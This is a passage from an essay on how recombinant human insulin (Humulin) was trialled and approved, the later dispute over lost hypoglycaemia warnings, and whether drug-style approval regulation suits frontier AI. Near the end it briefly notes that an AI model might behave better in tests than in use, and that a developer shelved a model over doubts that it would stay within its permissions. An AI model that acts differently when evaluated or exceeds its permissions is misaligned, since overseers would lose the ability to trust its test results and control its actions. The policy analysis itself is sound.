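Results were similarly mixed in patients new to insulin. Fineberg and colleagues compared 100 people who had taken BHI for a year with 121 who had taken purified pork insulin. After 12 months, 56 per cent of the BHI patients had no detectable bound insulin, against 40 per cent of the pork patients. Of those who developed antibodies, 11 of 55 on BHI and 3 of 77 on pork insulin later lost them. Average binding at 12 months was not significantly different, at 10 per cent with BHI and 12.6 per cent with pork, although binding had levelled off after six months in the BHI group and was still rising in the pork group.

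This comparison is weaker than it looks. The two groups came from separate trials run at different times. Only the pork trial was double-blind, and just two investigators took part in both. More of the BHI patients split their insulin into several daily doses. The analysis also left out anyone who had not completed a year of continuous treatment, so it would have missed patients who stopped early because of a bad reaction. Any of these could have shifted the result, though it's hard to see why they would all have favoured BHI.

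It was also unclear how much, if at all, patients benefited from having fewer antibodies. Over the period Fineberg and colleagues describe, one patient on BHI had two brief allergic episodes and two patients on pork insulin had allergic skin reactions, far too few cases to compare the treatments. Johnson, who had good reason to promote the product, left the clinical importance of the antibody results to long-term studies. BHI clearly provoked fewer antibodies than beef-pork insulin and probably slightly fewer than purified pork insulin. Lilly did not have to show that BHI was better than its rivals, because the law required only that a drug be safe and effective.

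### How many patients?

Sources differ on how many people took part before approval. Henry Miller, writing for the Cato Institute, refers to clinical trials "involving thousands of diabetics". The published studies described here included far fewer, with 228 patients on BHI (121 transferred patients, 100 new ones and the seven men in the crossover), not counting Schlüter and Kerp's patients.

Miller's figure could still be right. There were other trials in Europe and the United States, and Junod cites the transfer study as "Protocol 6", which suggests at least five more under the American IND. Landgraf and Sandow (2015), in *Recombinant Human Insulins*, note that companies never published details of many of the studies they submitted to regulators. Chance and Frank's total of about 3,400 patients with blood samples also seems to fit, but some of those patients may have joined after approval,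 because the total dates from 1993 and includes people treated for longer than anyone had been when Lilly applied.

The safest reading is that more than 200 patients took BHI in trials that outsiders can now examine, and that the full application may have covered many more. The number of patients affects how reassuring the safety record is. If nobody in a group of 228 has a particular reaction, its true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 76. In a group of 3,000, the upper limit would be 1 in 1,000.

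When Kruger and colleagues wrote in April 1983, their earliest patients had been on BHI for 26 months, so those patients had taken it for about 15 months when Lilly filed. Most patients in the American trials had probably taken it for less time by then.

### Five and a half months at the FDA

Lilly filed its NDA on 14 May 1982. In June investigators presented the results of the large trials at a meeting in San Francisco. The FDA approved Humulin on 28 October, 167 days after the filing. *Diabetes Care* published the full set of papers in its November-December issue, so most outside doctors could not read the detailed evidence until around the time of the decision or later.

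Junod gives the application number as 18-790, which is probably a misprint. The FDA's product listings show Humulin R, the fast-acting form that the approval letter covered, under 18-780.

Britain approved the drug on 26 August 1982 and West Germany on 13 October, both before the United States. Johnson also lists the Netherlands among the countries that approved it that year.

Miller contrasts the FDA's five-month review of Humulin with an average of 30.5 months for new drugs at the time. Even the whole period from the first injection in London to American approval was shorter than that average, at a little over 27 months.

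He gives two main reasons: the FDA already had long experience with insulin and with drugs made by microorganisms, and Lilly knew insulin well, which showed in its purification, laboratory work and trials. Skyler similarly argues that because doctors had used insulin for decades, Lilly could document general safety and effectiveness fairly easily, and the reviewers could concentrate on whether recombinant production had introduced new problems. A drug with an unfamiliar effect on the body would not have had this advantage, so the average for all new drugs is not quite a fair comparison.

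The five-month count also leaves out work the FDA did before the application arrived. Its Bureau of Drugs sponsored a conference on recombinant insulin and growth hormone on 3 and 4 June 1980, six weeks before anyone received an injection. Solomon Sobel, the director of the reviewing division, recruited a molecular biologist and a chemist to prepare for the application, and Skyler credits this early preparation with enabling the agency to act quickly. Junod describes FDA and Lilly scientists solving fermentation and contamination problems together at Lilly's plants. By May 1982 the reviewers had probably already seen, and perhaps helped settle, many of the questions that would otherwise have delayed them.

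Miller recalls that his team was ready to recommend approval after four months, but his supervisor refused, saying that if anything went wrong "people will say we rushed it". A month later, while the supervisor was on holiday, Miller took the file to the division director, who signed it. Miller uses the story to argue that regulators delay good drugs to protect themselves, but one anecdote is not enough to establish that. His account of the events is plausible and its timing fits the known dates, but it comes from one participant.

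### Who led the review

Miller describes himself as the medical reviewer and head of the evaluation team. Junod, the FDA's historian, names three others as the most active reviewers: Sobel, the chemist Yuan-Yuan Chiu and John Gueriguian, whom Junod calls the division's medical director.

Both versions have independent support. Gueriguian edited the proceedings of the June 1980 conference, so he was working on the subject two years before Lilly filed. Miller says that *The New York Times* quoted him on its front page two days after the approval, which would be odd for someone with a minor role. He trained as a physician and molecular biologist and may have been one of the two specialists Sobel recruited, though Skyler doesn't name them.

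The accounts are easier to reconcile if "led" can mean more than one thing. Miller may well have run the day-to-day evaluation of the medical evidence while Chiu handled the chemistry and more senior officials oversaw the whole review. Each account also reflects its source, since Miller was writing about his own career and Junod quotes Sobel at length. The accounts agree that the division director made the final decision. Sobel signed the letter, and later told Junod that it was "the most important document I ever signed", apart from his marriage licence.

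## What the approval of Humulin left unsettled

The main Humulin trials measured doses, blood sugar control and antibodies. In 1987, two doctors in Switzerland, Teuscher and Berger, described some patients who said that since changing to human insulin they no longer noticed when their blood sugar was falling. All of the trials' measures could miss this problem.

Low blood sugar, or hypoglycaemia, is a constant risk for anyone who injects insulin. As glucose falls, the body releases adrenaline and other hormones, and the patient usually begins to sweat, tremble or feel hungry. Those early signs leave time to eat something sugary. If glucose keeps falling, the brain gets too little of it, and the patient may become confused, have a seizure or lose consciousness. Someone whose first symptom is confusion may be unable to treat themselves.

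Tattersall's *Pitfalls of changing the type of insulin* describes an earlier case, a long-acting insulin of the 1930s that could cause severe hypoglycaemia without warning, especially at night. One American specialist advised patients who took it not to sleep alone.

The 1987 report was weak evidence on its own. Michael Berger (not the Berger who co-wrote the report) pointed out in a sceptical editorial, *Human insulin* (1987), that it relied on three cases and on interviews with selected patients up to four years after they had switched insulins. Many people also lose their warning symptoms after years of diabetes, so some of these patients might have lost them on any insulin.

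Tattersall, who chaired the British Diabetic Association's medical advisory committee at the time, writes that 80 per cent of patients in England switched to human insulin between 1983 and 1989. He blames the manufacturers' marketing, and says that many patients got little explanation beyond a pharmacist's remark that their old insulin was no longer available. *Hypoglycaemia and human insulin*, an article in the *Drug and Therapeutics Bulletin*, reported that several hundred British patients were preparing to sue.

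### The Swiss hospital study

The most alarming numbers came from *Risk of severe hypoglycaemia in insulin treated diabetic patients* (1991), a case-control study by Egger, Davey Smith, Teuscher and colleagues. In such a study, researchers start with people who have suffered a harm and check whether they were more likely than similar people to have taken the suspected drug. The cases were 112 admissions for hypoglycaemia at eight hospitals in the canton of Berne between 1984 and 1987. The controls were 225 visits to the same hospitals for other reasons by insulin users of the same sex and similar age.

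Patients were using human insulin in 46 per cent of admissions for hypoglycaemia and 34 per cent of other admissions. After matching, people on human insulin had 2.4 times the rate of admission for hypoglycaemia (95 per cent confidence interval 1.3 to 4.4). Adjusting for blood sugar control, past comas and other risk factors raised the figure to 3.0. With a second set of controls, from the local diabetes association, the figure was 2.2.

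Such studies are often biased because doctors give a new drug to the patients who are doing worst. That probably didn't happen much here, because two common pork insulins disappeared from the Swiss market in 1986 and pharmacists handed out the human versions instead, often without the doctor knowing when the switch happened. Human insulin's share of sales rose from 4 per cent in 1984 to 59 per cent in 1987, while yearly admissions for hypoglycaemia at the eight hospitals rose from 19 to 44.

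Little of this insulin came from bacteria, though. In 112 of the 129 admissions on human insulin, the patient was using a semisynthetic product, which manufacturers made by chemically replacing one amino acid in pork insulin. In *Human insulin* (1991), a set of letters to the *BMJ*, Jeffcoate of Britain's National Institute for Biological Standards and Control complained that commentators were wrongly treating the Swiss findings as evidence against genetic engineering.

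Jeffcoate was right about that, but his argument is only a partial defense of Humulin. He also wrote that no known test could distinguish the two kinds of human insulin. If human insulin itself weakened the warning symptoms, Humulin presumably would too.

### Blinded comparisons

Patients who have heard that human insulin masks the warning symptoms of hypoglycemia may start to notice every time the symptoms don't appear. A double-blind crossover trial is the best way to check whether the insulin is responsible.

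One such trial, reported by Berger, Keller and colleagues (1989) in *Warning symptoms of hypoglycaemia during treatment with human and porcine insulin*, did find a difference. (This Berger was Teuscher's co-author.) In the trial, 32 patients took each insulin for twelve weeks. Doses and blood sugar were much the same in both periods, and patients had 171 episodes of hypoglycaemia on human insulin and 150 on pork. At the end, 18 of the 32 reported reduced awareness of hypoglycaemia on human insulin and 6 on pork. Hunger and sweating, without any sign that the brain was short of glucose, were the first warning in 41 per cent of episodes on pork insulin and 20 per cent on human.

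Other investigators recruited people who had already complained about human insulin, which should have made a real effect easier to find. A British team searched the records of about 6,000 diabetics and found seven who seemed to have lost the warning symptoms of low blood sugar on human insulin and regained them on animal insulin. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Human Insulin Danger Refuted* (1991), the seven couldn't tell the two insulins apart in a test, and neither insulin reproduced the loss.

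In *Double blind clinical and laboratory study of hypoglycaemia* (1993), Gale, Lomas and colleagues gave 17 such patients two months on each insulin. The patients reported 136 episodes on human insulin, eight of them severe, and 149 on pork, nine of them severe. In the laboratory, the team then slowly lowered each patient's blood glucose. With either insulin, patients became aware of the fall at the same average level, 2.5 millimoles per litre, and released the same amount of adrenaline.

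In a larger trial, 50 patients completed four one-month periods, two on human insulin and two on pork insulin, in random order. Patients had reduced or no awareness in 64 per cent of hypoglycaemic episodes on human insulin and 69 per cent on pork. Only two patients correctly identified the order of their treatments, while random guessing among the six possible orders should have produced eight or nine correct answers.

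Campaigners were not persuaded. *The Bellagio Report* (1996), published by the Insulin Dependent Diabetes Trust and written by a group that again included Teuscher, argued that trials change what they measure. Patients in a trial might see a doctor every two to four weeks instead of once or twice a year, and they take more care. An episode of hypoglycaemia can also dull the warning symptoms for days afterwards, whichever insulin caused it. In the Trust's own case reports, people took an average of 1.1 years to recognise the problem, far longer than these trials lasted.

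The point about duration is fair. But the 1989 trial, which the campaigners cite, found its difference within twelve weeks, and people who write to a campaign group are not a random sample of patients. The negative trials make it unlikely that human insulin caused most of the complaints, but they had too few participants to exclude an effect in a small minority.

### Stricter control as the cause

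If human insulin wasn't to blame, something else must explain why so many people lost the warning symptoms of low blood sugar around the time they switched. Michael Berger suggested that the switch often brought stricter treatment, because doctors and patients tend to try harder to bring blood sugar down to normal when a prescription changes. A patient with lower average blood sugar has less far to fall before an episode begins. The body also adapts to low glucose by releasing less adrenaline, so the sweating and trembling come late or not at all. One episode can then make the next harder to notice. On this account, patients would blame the new insulin because the trouble began when they switched to it, even though the stricter treatment was the cause.

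Stricter blood sugar control could certainly produce an effect this large. In a large American trial of intensive treatment, which Egger and colleagues cite, patients under strict control had 54.1 severe episodes of hypoglycemia per 100 person-years, compared with 17.4 in the other group. The ratio is about three, the same as the effect the Swiss team attributed to human insulin.

Michael Berger also had figures from his own clinic in Düsseldorf. Patients who joined its teaching programme in 1982, when it used only pork insulin, averaged 0.22 severe episodes a year. Those who joined in 1985 and 1986, when it used only human insulin, averaged 0.16. Average blood sugar control at follow-up was the same in both groups. The patients were not randomly assigned, and the clinic's teaching may have improved between the two periods, but the comparison shows no sign that human insulin was more dangerous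 when control was equal.

But stricter control doesn't explain everything. When the Swiss hospital team adjusted for it, their estimate rose. The adjustment was rough, because about half of the admissions had no long-term measure of control and the team had to rely on a few glucose readings. The 1989 crossover is stronger evidence, since awareness differed between the two periods even though control was equal.

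Everett and Kerr (1994), in *Changing from Porcine to Human Insulin*, concluded that severe hypoglycaemia and deaths from hypoglycaemia had not increased after the change, but that a small number of patients still reported different warning symptoms. Tattersall thinks nobody ever settled the role of the insulin itself. He remembers one exceptionally difficult patient whose diabetes became stable after a reluctant return to beef insulin.

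A large enough trial could have settled most of it. Egger and colleagues calculated that if 5 per cent of patients have a severe episode each year, investigators would need to follow about 1,160 people for a year to detect a doubling of the risk.

### No proven advantage

Most of the trials that investigators did run were much smaller. Cochrane's *'Human' insulin versus animal insulin in people with diabetes mellitus*, a 2005 review by Richter and Neises, collected 45 randomised trials lasting at least a month, with 2,156 participants in total, or about 48 per trial. Richter and Neises found no significant difference in blood sugar control or episodes of hypoglycaemia, and no relevant difference in insulin dose or antibodies. They rated most of the trials as methodologically poor, and much of the evidence again concerned semisynthetic insulin.

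They also found that nobody had properly studied quality of life, diabetic complications or mortality, the outcomes patients care about most. Diabetes damages the eyes, kidneys and nerves over many years, and controlling blood sugar is valuable mainly because it prevents that damage. Two insulins that control blood sugar equally well will probably prevent the damage equally well, but no high-quality trial had tested this.

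Richter and Neises mainly criticized companies for introducing human insulin without adequately comparing it with animal insulin or proving any advantage over purified pork insulin. They feared that the same could happen with other heavily promoted products. The criticism about inadequate comparison seems a bit harsh for blood sugar control, which investigators had compared in several double-blind trials before the approval, but it is fair for any effect that takes longer than a few months to appear. The criticism about unproven advantage is a complaint about the law and the marketing, because the FDA had no power to require that Humulin work better than existing insulins.

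The usual defense of recombinant insulin is that a secure supply was itself a benefit. Lilly expected the number of insulin users to outgrow the supply of animal glands, and a product only as good as pork insulin would still be useful if pork insulin ran short. Holt, in a retrospective on the paper that first described the bacterial method, agrees that the method helped meet growing demand as diabetes spread worldwide. He also quotes Gale's 1989 verdict that the brilliance of the invention "has not been matched by corresponding clinical benefit".

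Comparisons of clinical benefit leave out supply. The need for a secure supply was a good reason to approve Humulin, but a poor one for moving millions of contented patients onto human insulin, because a second source adds security only while the first remains on sale. Michael Berger noted that by 1987 companies had stopped selling animal insulin in some countries. Semisynthetic insulin did not ease the shortage of glands, since it was made from pork insulin. By 2005, Cochrane was reporting concern that people in developing countries might lose access to animal insulin.

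### What a clean record can rule out

Even an excellent trial can miss a rare harm, and simple arithmetic gives the limit. Suppose a drug harms each patient with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that one patient escapes is 1 − p, and the chance that all n patients escape is (1 − p)ⁿ. If a trial finds no cases, p might be zero, but it might also be small enough for the investigators to have been lucky. The conventional upper bound is the value of p at which such luck would occur only 5 per cent of the time:

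(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is very close to −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is roughly −p, so np is about 3 and p is about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, credit this "rule of three" to the statistician Hanley and recommend it when n is above 30. They wanted surgeons to stop treating a short series of disaster-free operations as proof of safety.

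For Humulin, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/121, or about 2.5 per cent, for the transfer study and 3/3,400, or about 0.09 per cent, for the patients whose blood Lilly eventually tested. Cutting the bound to a tenth takes ten times as many patients, which is why sponsors rarely try to detect very rare harms before approval. The same arithmetic limits what testers can conclude about rare failures in AI systems.

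Regulators accept that safety trials cannot rule out rare reactions. Under a guideline published by the FDA, they accept 100 patients treated for a year as part of the safety evidence for a drug, because if none has a serious reaction, the yearly rate is probably no more than 3 per cent. They expect about 1,500 people to have taken the drug in total, including those who took it only briefly. If none of the 1,500 had a particular reaction, its rate could still be 1 in 500 by the rule of three.

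The rule is also optimistic because it assumes that someone would have recognised the harm, which is doubtful for a change in warning symptoms, and that the harm doesn't otherwise occur. Hypoglycaemia happens on every insulin, so investigators had to find an increase rather than a first case. If 5 per cent of patients had a severe episode each year, 121 people followed for three months would have about 1.5 episodes between them. Doubling the risk would raise that to about three, and investigators could not have distinguished the two rates.

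### Watching a drug after sale

Since trials leave these gaps, regulators also rely on post-market surveillance. Much of it starts with doctors and patients who report suspected reactions to the maker or the regulator. These reports can draw on millions of users, but they have no comparison group, and publicity can greatly increase their number. IDDT mentions some 3,000 letters to the British Diabetic Association about human insulin. Britain had roughly 250,000 insulin users, but dividing one number by the other would not give a rate of harm, because many people with the problem never wrote and some who wrote had probably misidentified the cause.

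Reports like these are most useful for raising a suspicion that someone can then test, as happened after 1987. Surveillance after approval can also replace some of the evidence needed before sale. According to the copy of the safety guideline held by Japan's regulator, the PMDA, Japan would accept as few as 500 patients before approval because of its surveillance afterwards.

A regulator that finds a harm must also be able to act on it. For most of Humulin's history, the FDA's powers shrank once it had approved a drug. According to the National Academies' *Challenges for the FDA* (2007), the agency had complete control before approval over how and by whom a drug could be used. Afterwards, it could mainly withdraw the approval or try persuasion. Withdrawal is a poor remedy when a drug keeps people alive and only a minority have trouble with it.

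A label warning suits that situation better. IDDT quotes an American label which told doctors that the early warnings were "less pronounced or different" for a few patients who had changed from animal insulin, and says the FDA had this printed in bold from 1991. But the FDA's *Guidance for Industry on Safety Labeling Changes* (2012) says that, although the agency could always request such changes, its authority was "relatively limited" until 2007.

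Congress strengthened these powers in September 2007. From 25 March 2008, the FDA could require certain studies and clinical trials of drugs already on sale, according to its *Postmarketing requirements and commitments legislative background*. It could also require a change to a safety label and order one if the company resisted, according to an FDA staff manual (2019). For some drugs it could require a risk evaluation and mitigation strategy, a plan to keep the drug's benefits greater than its risks. In 2018 Congress expanded the harms covered to include some cases in which a drug becomes less effective, and DIA Global Forum's *Around the Globe* describes a 2025 draft guidance that applies this to labels. With such powers in 1987, the FDA might have been able to make manufacturers run the 1,160-patient trial needed to settle the dispute.

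### Why Humulin was an easy case

Few new products will be as easy to judge as Humulin. Lilly was copying a known molecule, so its chemists could compare the bacterial product with the natural hormone. A company with a wholly new drug has no existing molecule to compare it with.

Doctors also had sixty years of experience with insulin, so they knew roughly what dose to give, what an overdose looked like and how to treat one. Even the loss of warning symptoms had a precedent, although this didn't prevent the dispute.

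The main endpoint, blood glucose, was quick to measure. In one of the experiments Michael Berger describes, it reached its lowest point in seven healthy men about an hour after an injection of either human or pork insulin. Investigators could see on the same day whether the drug lowered blood glucose, but they would have needed years to see whether it prevented blindness or kidney failure.

Finally, the side effects fell almost entirely on the person taking the drug, though a driver who passes out at the wheel can also hurt others. The patient who was harmed could usually report it and ask for a different insulin. Watkins, a diabetes specialist at King's College Hospital in London, advised colleagues in the *Human insulin* letters to take such patients seriously and switch them back to their previous insulin.

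## Approval regulation and the argument for applying it to AI

"An FDA for AI" could mean several things, because the FDA regulates different products differently. It inspects food factories, but a company can generally launch a new breakfast cereal without its permission. People who use the phrase usually have in mind the way the FDA regulates new drugs, which *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) calls approval regulation. Under the paper's definition, a regulator requires a firm to test a product before taking a further step, such as selling it, and uses the results to decide whether to allow that step.

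The further step can be something other than a sale. The FDA, for instance, uses the IND to control whether a sponsor may begin testing a drug in people. Carpenter, a political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, defined the regime more narrowly in an early draft, *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which covered only marketing. The broader definition suits AI better because a regulator might want to require approval before a developer trains a powerful model, well before anyone can buy it.

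### Five things that are not approval

Governments have other ways to oversee a risky product, and people sometimes describe these as FDA-style too.

Disclosure rules make firms report what they know. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 required developers of certain powerful models to give the government some of their test results. The order did not make release depend on officials' approval, even if a result was worrying. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

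Through registration, a regulator learns who is making what. American food factories have to register with the FDA, which helps the agency find them for inspections or trace a contaminated product, but the agency doesn't evaluate each new recipe.

In a voluntary review, the government examines a product only if the firm agrees. The US government adopted this approach for frontier models in June 2026, with reviews of up to 30 days. It gained no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026).

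Conformity assessment is the closest of these to approval. Under the EU AI Act, the maker of a high-risk system, such as software that ranks job applicants, will have to check it against the Act's requirements before selling it. But in most cases the maker can do the check itself and declare that the system conforms, so no public authority has to study the evidence and reach a decision.

Liability applies after harm has occurred. The British patients who prepared to sue over human insulin were relying on it. A court can award compensation, and the prospect of paying it may make a firm more careful, but liability does not require anyone to examine the product before it goes on sale.

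Approval can coexist with registration, disclosure and liability. Drug companies register their factories, disclose side effects and face lawsuits, but they also need an approved new drug application (NDA). Carpenter and Ezell make this point against critics who argue that liability or self-regulation would be enough for AI. Even if those methods are useful, that doesn't show that approval would add nothing.

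### Why the veto has to depend on the tests

Approval regulation needs both a veto and testing. Without testing, the veto is only a barrier to entry, like a fee or a form. If there is testing but no veto, the firm decides how much to test and what to do about a bad result.

A simple example shows why this matters. Suppose a company thinks there is a 1 in 5 chance that its new product is harmful. It would earn $100 million from a safe product and lose $20 million on a harmful one, mostly in compensation, while the public would lose far more. A $10 million test would reveal which kind it has. If the company sells without testing, its expected profit in millions is

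0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 20 = 76

If it tests first and drops a harmful product, its expected profit is

0.8 × 100 − 10 = 70

So the company skips the test. If a regulator won't allow a sale without it, the company runs the test, because the choice is then between 70 and nothing.

Liability could also make testing the more profitable choice, even without a regulator, if selling a harmful product would cost the company more than $50 million. This works only if victims can trace the harm to the company and the company can afford to pay, and both are doubtful for AI. *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), a report from the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, calls proof of causation a significant barrier and says that large technology firms often build fines into their annual budgets. A large enough disaster would also cost more than any firm could pay.

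The example assumes a perfect test, but real firms have to decide how much evidence to collect. Carpenter and Ezell argue that a regulator will usually demand more evidence than a firm would want for itself, so firms run more tests and follow the regulator's preferred methods more closely. Most of the cost of approval comes from those tests rather than from the regulator's review.

Drug companies' behaviour after approval suggests how much the regulator's power to refuse approval motivates them to complete studies. Carpenter and Ezell cite work by Moore and Furberg on drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. Five years later, companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to run further studies. Some of those studies may have needed more than five years, so the figure may exaggerate the neglect. Still, the companies could not have sold the drugs at all without finishing the studies required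 for approval.

Firms also have reason to behave well because they will need the regulator's approval again. Drug companies make more money from new drugs than from old ones, partly because patents expire, so even a very profitable company depends on future approvals. A good reputation with the regulator can improve a company's chances of approval and shorten the wait. Lilly, for instance, needed the FDA's approval again when it changed how it made Humulin.

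This incentive might be even stronger for the leading AI developers, which replace their models far more often than drug companies replace their drugs. It would be weak for a start-up with a single product, and weaker still for someone who puts a model online for anyone to copy and doesn't plan to release another.

Approval can also produce knowledge that firms would otherwise have little reason to pay for. AI Now cites the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski's argument that nobody knew much about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. This argument probably overstates the FDA's role, since Carpenter and Ezell describe its standards as developing alongside pharmacology and statistics. But AI developers know a great deal about their models that outsiders don't, and a regulator with control over whether models are released could require developers to disclose it.

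### How the FDA became a model for AI

The proposal to require approval for AI systems predates ChatGPT. Tutt (2017) argued in *An FDA for Algorithms* that criminal law and lawsuits could not handle the harms of increasingly complex algorithms, and that firms should need a federal agency's approval to sell certain kinds. Tutt thought such algorithms resembled drugs because experts may be able to show that either works without fully understanding why. In an earlier version of the paper, Tutt proposed that the agency have the power to sort algorithms into classes by risk, keep the dangerous ones off the market until trials had shown them to be safe and effective, and restrict how people used them. This proposal closely follows drug law, including the idea that approval covers an intended use.

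*AI Algorithms Need FDA-Style Drug Trials*, an essay by Groth, Nitzberg and Russell, applies the sequence of drug trials to AI. It points out that the FDA expects tests in animals and then in small groups of people before a company can sell a drug widely. Programmers usually check only that new code runs as intended and doesn't break the rest of the system. The essay compares this to checking a drug for contaminants without testing its active ingredients. For Lilly's insulin, that would have meant checking purity by chromatography without testing the drug in patients.

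The idea reached Congress on 16 May 2023, when a Senate subcommittee heard from Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the industry. In written answers to the senators, Marcus (2023) recommended an "FDA-like regulatory regime" for large-scale deployment that would balance risks and benefits. The number of people a system would reach would determine whether the regime applied. He also wanted audits after deployment and a national AI agency. According to the law firm Pillsbury, he discussed requiring developers to present a safety case and prove that a system's benefits outweighed its harms.

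Altman proposed an agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke the licence. He also wanted audits by independent experts and specific tests that a model would have to pass before deployment, such as a test of whether it could copy itself. He didn't mention the FDA in these recommendations, but a libertarian critic soon accused him of wanting an "FDA-style agency".

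Licensing a developer differs from approving a product. A licensed bank can usually offer a new kind of loan without asking its regulator again, whereas a drug company needs approval for each new drug. Altman's scheme combined the two. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley leaned towards licensing the developer in the framework they published in September 2023. Makers of sophisticated general-purpose models would register with an independent oversight body, and to be licensed they would need programmes for risk management, pre-deployment testing and incident reporting. The framework borrowed the FDA's requirements for permission to operate and for reporting side effects. It was less clear whether officials would examine each model's test results and decide whether it could be released, which Carpenter and Ezell's definition requires.

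The proposal had some support in the industry. Microsoft was lobbying for licences, and its president, Brad Smith, testified at the senators' next hearing on AI (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Oversight of A.I.*, 2023). Some critics saw this support as a warning sign, because rules that are expensive to follow can protect large companies from smaller rivals.

*Safe before Sale* (2023), which Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop wrote for the Ada Lovelace Institute, borrowed much more of the FDA's work. The AI Now Institute quotes its praise for the agency's oversight "from pre-design through to post-market monitoring". Carpenter and Ezell cite Stein and Dunlop for the idea that companies that build products on someone else's model may need approval too. Approving a model only when it is sold would miss many risks, since customers can add ones that the original developer never tested.

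AI Now was more selective about what to borrow from the FDA. It called an "FDA for AI" a "blunt metaphor" and took no position on whether to create a new agency. It wanted regulators to copy the FDA's power to make firms produce information and its insistence on evidence that a product works. It argued that debates about AI tend to concentrate on harm, although nobody can judge whether a risk is worth taking without evidence of the benefit. Insulin can kill, so a regulator who looked only at harm would have had little reason to approve it.

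Some advocates describe the FDA as stricter than it is. Javorsky of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, argues in *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence* that the FDA removed the advantage of cutting corners by making every company test its drugs. That is a good argument, and it applies to AI firms that fear losing a race. But Javorsky also says that new drugs must be at least as good as existing treatments to reach the market. American law has no such general rule, and the FDA did not apply one to Humulin.

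By 2026 even the Trump administration was comparing AI systems to drugs. In May, Kevin Hassett, the president's top economic adviser, said the White House was considering an order under which AI systems would be released after they had been "proven safe, just like an FDA drug" (Bloomberg, *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says*, 2026). The administration settled for voluntary review instead.

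Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, took up the idea on a podcast that October (Shibu, 2026, *He Helped Create Modern AI*). The Chinese news site 凤凰网 gives his reasoning in *“AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* (2026). A company can't sell a drug it has invented until it convinces the FDA, which takes a great deal of work and about a billion dollars. Hinton thinks AI should face at least that kind of burden of proof.

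According to 虎嗅网's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026), Hinton had recently attended a private briefing for US senators where the idea came up. He does not want to stop AI, which he considers too useful and profitable for that to be realistic. He thinks that AI can help test other AI systems but that people should decide which risks to accept.

OpenAI had just shelved its latest model because its own tests raised doubts about whether the model would follow instructions and stay within its permissions. A supporter of self-regulation could cite this as evidence that firms already test their products and hold back dangerous ones. Hinton would presumably answer that OpenAI chose the tests, set the standard and could have released the model anyway.

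### Six premises

These authors want different things, and none of them sets out the whole argument for applying drug-style approval to AI. It seems to need six premises:

1. There is a definable product for the regulator to approve.
2. The regulator will demand evidence about real outcomes.
3. Tests can reveal the main harms.
4. Developers can widen exposure in steps while any harm stays contained.
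5. The errors that approval prevents outweigh the cost of delay.
6. The regulator can see development and withhold release.

Humulin met all six conditions fairly well. Carpenter and Ezell drew up a similar list from the history of drugs and medical devices, and they doubt that frontier AI meets several of those conditions yet.

#### A definable product

Humulin was a single molecule, and Lilly could show in the laboratory that one batch matched another. The FDA therefore knew what it was approving, and investigators could combine results from different patients because every patient had taken the same drug.

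Carpenter and Ezell doubt that regulators can clearly define a frontier model as a product. A developer or customer can change a model's behaviour by fine-tuning it (training it a little further) or connecting it to other software. It is unclear how large a change would make the model a new product, or how far an incident with one version should count against another. AI Now thinks FDA methods work best for finished applications with a specific use, such as software that reads scans. For general-purpose models, it suggests looking at financial regulation, which deals with risks that spread through a whole system.

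#### Evidence about real outcomes

Lilly had to show what its insulin did in people with diabetes, though mainly through blood sugar rather than long-term health.

Carpenter and Ezell mention a weakness in the approval model itself, though they do not list it among their main doubts about AI. In some fields, most or all new drugs are now approved on surrogate endpoints, measurements such as tumour size that stand in for outcomes such as survival. Surrogates are reasonable when researchers have good evidence that they predict the real outcome, as they had for blood sugar. An AI developer can easily report a test score, but the score may be a poor predictor of what happens when people use the system. If the regulator accepted such scores too readily, its approval would resemble the FDA's but provide little of the same protection.

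#### Tests that reveal the main harms

The FDA's reviewers knew roughly what could go wrong with insulin. The trials were large enough to pick up common problems but too small to prevent the later dispute over warning symptoms.

This premise is perhaps the weakest for frontier AI, according to Carpenter and Ezell. With most drugs, specialists know which harms to look for. They have measured liver damage for decades, for instance, and can estimate how often it occurs and how serious it is likely to be. With AI, regulators may be able to identify a possible harm but not estimate its probability, which economists call Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight. They may also not have thought of the harm at all.

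Developers look for unexpected problems through red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. Carpenter and Ezell compare it to the stress tests that financial regulators use. Those tests examine scenarios that someone has already imagined, and before the 2008 crisis they did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. An AI model might also behave better in a test than in use.

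Requiring developers to show that a model is safe before releasing it, as an advocate of approval might suggest in reply, only helps if some developers could do so. If no available test can provide good evidence of safety, a strict regulator will reject every frontier model, which amounts to a ban, and a lenient one will approve them on evidence that means little. Anyone who wants approval but not a ban, as Hinton apparently does, therefore needs tests that are reasonably informative, though they can be imperfect, as drug trials are.

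Carpenter and Ezell also warn against refusing a product just because someone can imagine a catastrophe. Regulators would have to consider how likely the catastrophe is and how people would respond. This advice is sensible but hard to follow when the probabilities are unknown.

#### Exposure in steps

Lilly first tested recombinant insulin in a few healthy men and moved on to patients as the evidence improved. If the insulin had harmed someone, the harm would mostly have been limited to that person, and the investigators could have stopped the injections.

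The escape of altered bacteria was the only risk that might have spread by itself, and the NIH oversaw that risk. Approval at the point of sale would have come too late to prevent an escape.

Few people would want to steal a drug that has failed its trials, but a thief who copies an unreleased AI model can run it or alter it. Carpenter and Ezell worry that a limited trial may therefore not limit the danger, and they ask whether a regulator should have to approve some large training runs as well as the model's release. The case for widening access gradually is much stronger for less dangerous systems, because the developer can often switch the system off and most of the harm would be local.

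#### The cost of delay

Humulin was also an unusually easy case. The FDA approved it in 167 days, and patients could use pork or beef insulin while they waited. Wrongly rejecting it would have done them little harm in the short run, whereas wrongly approving it could have harmed people who already had a good alternative.

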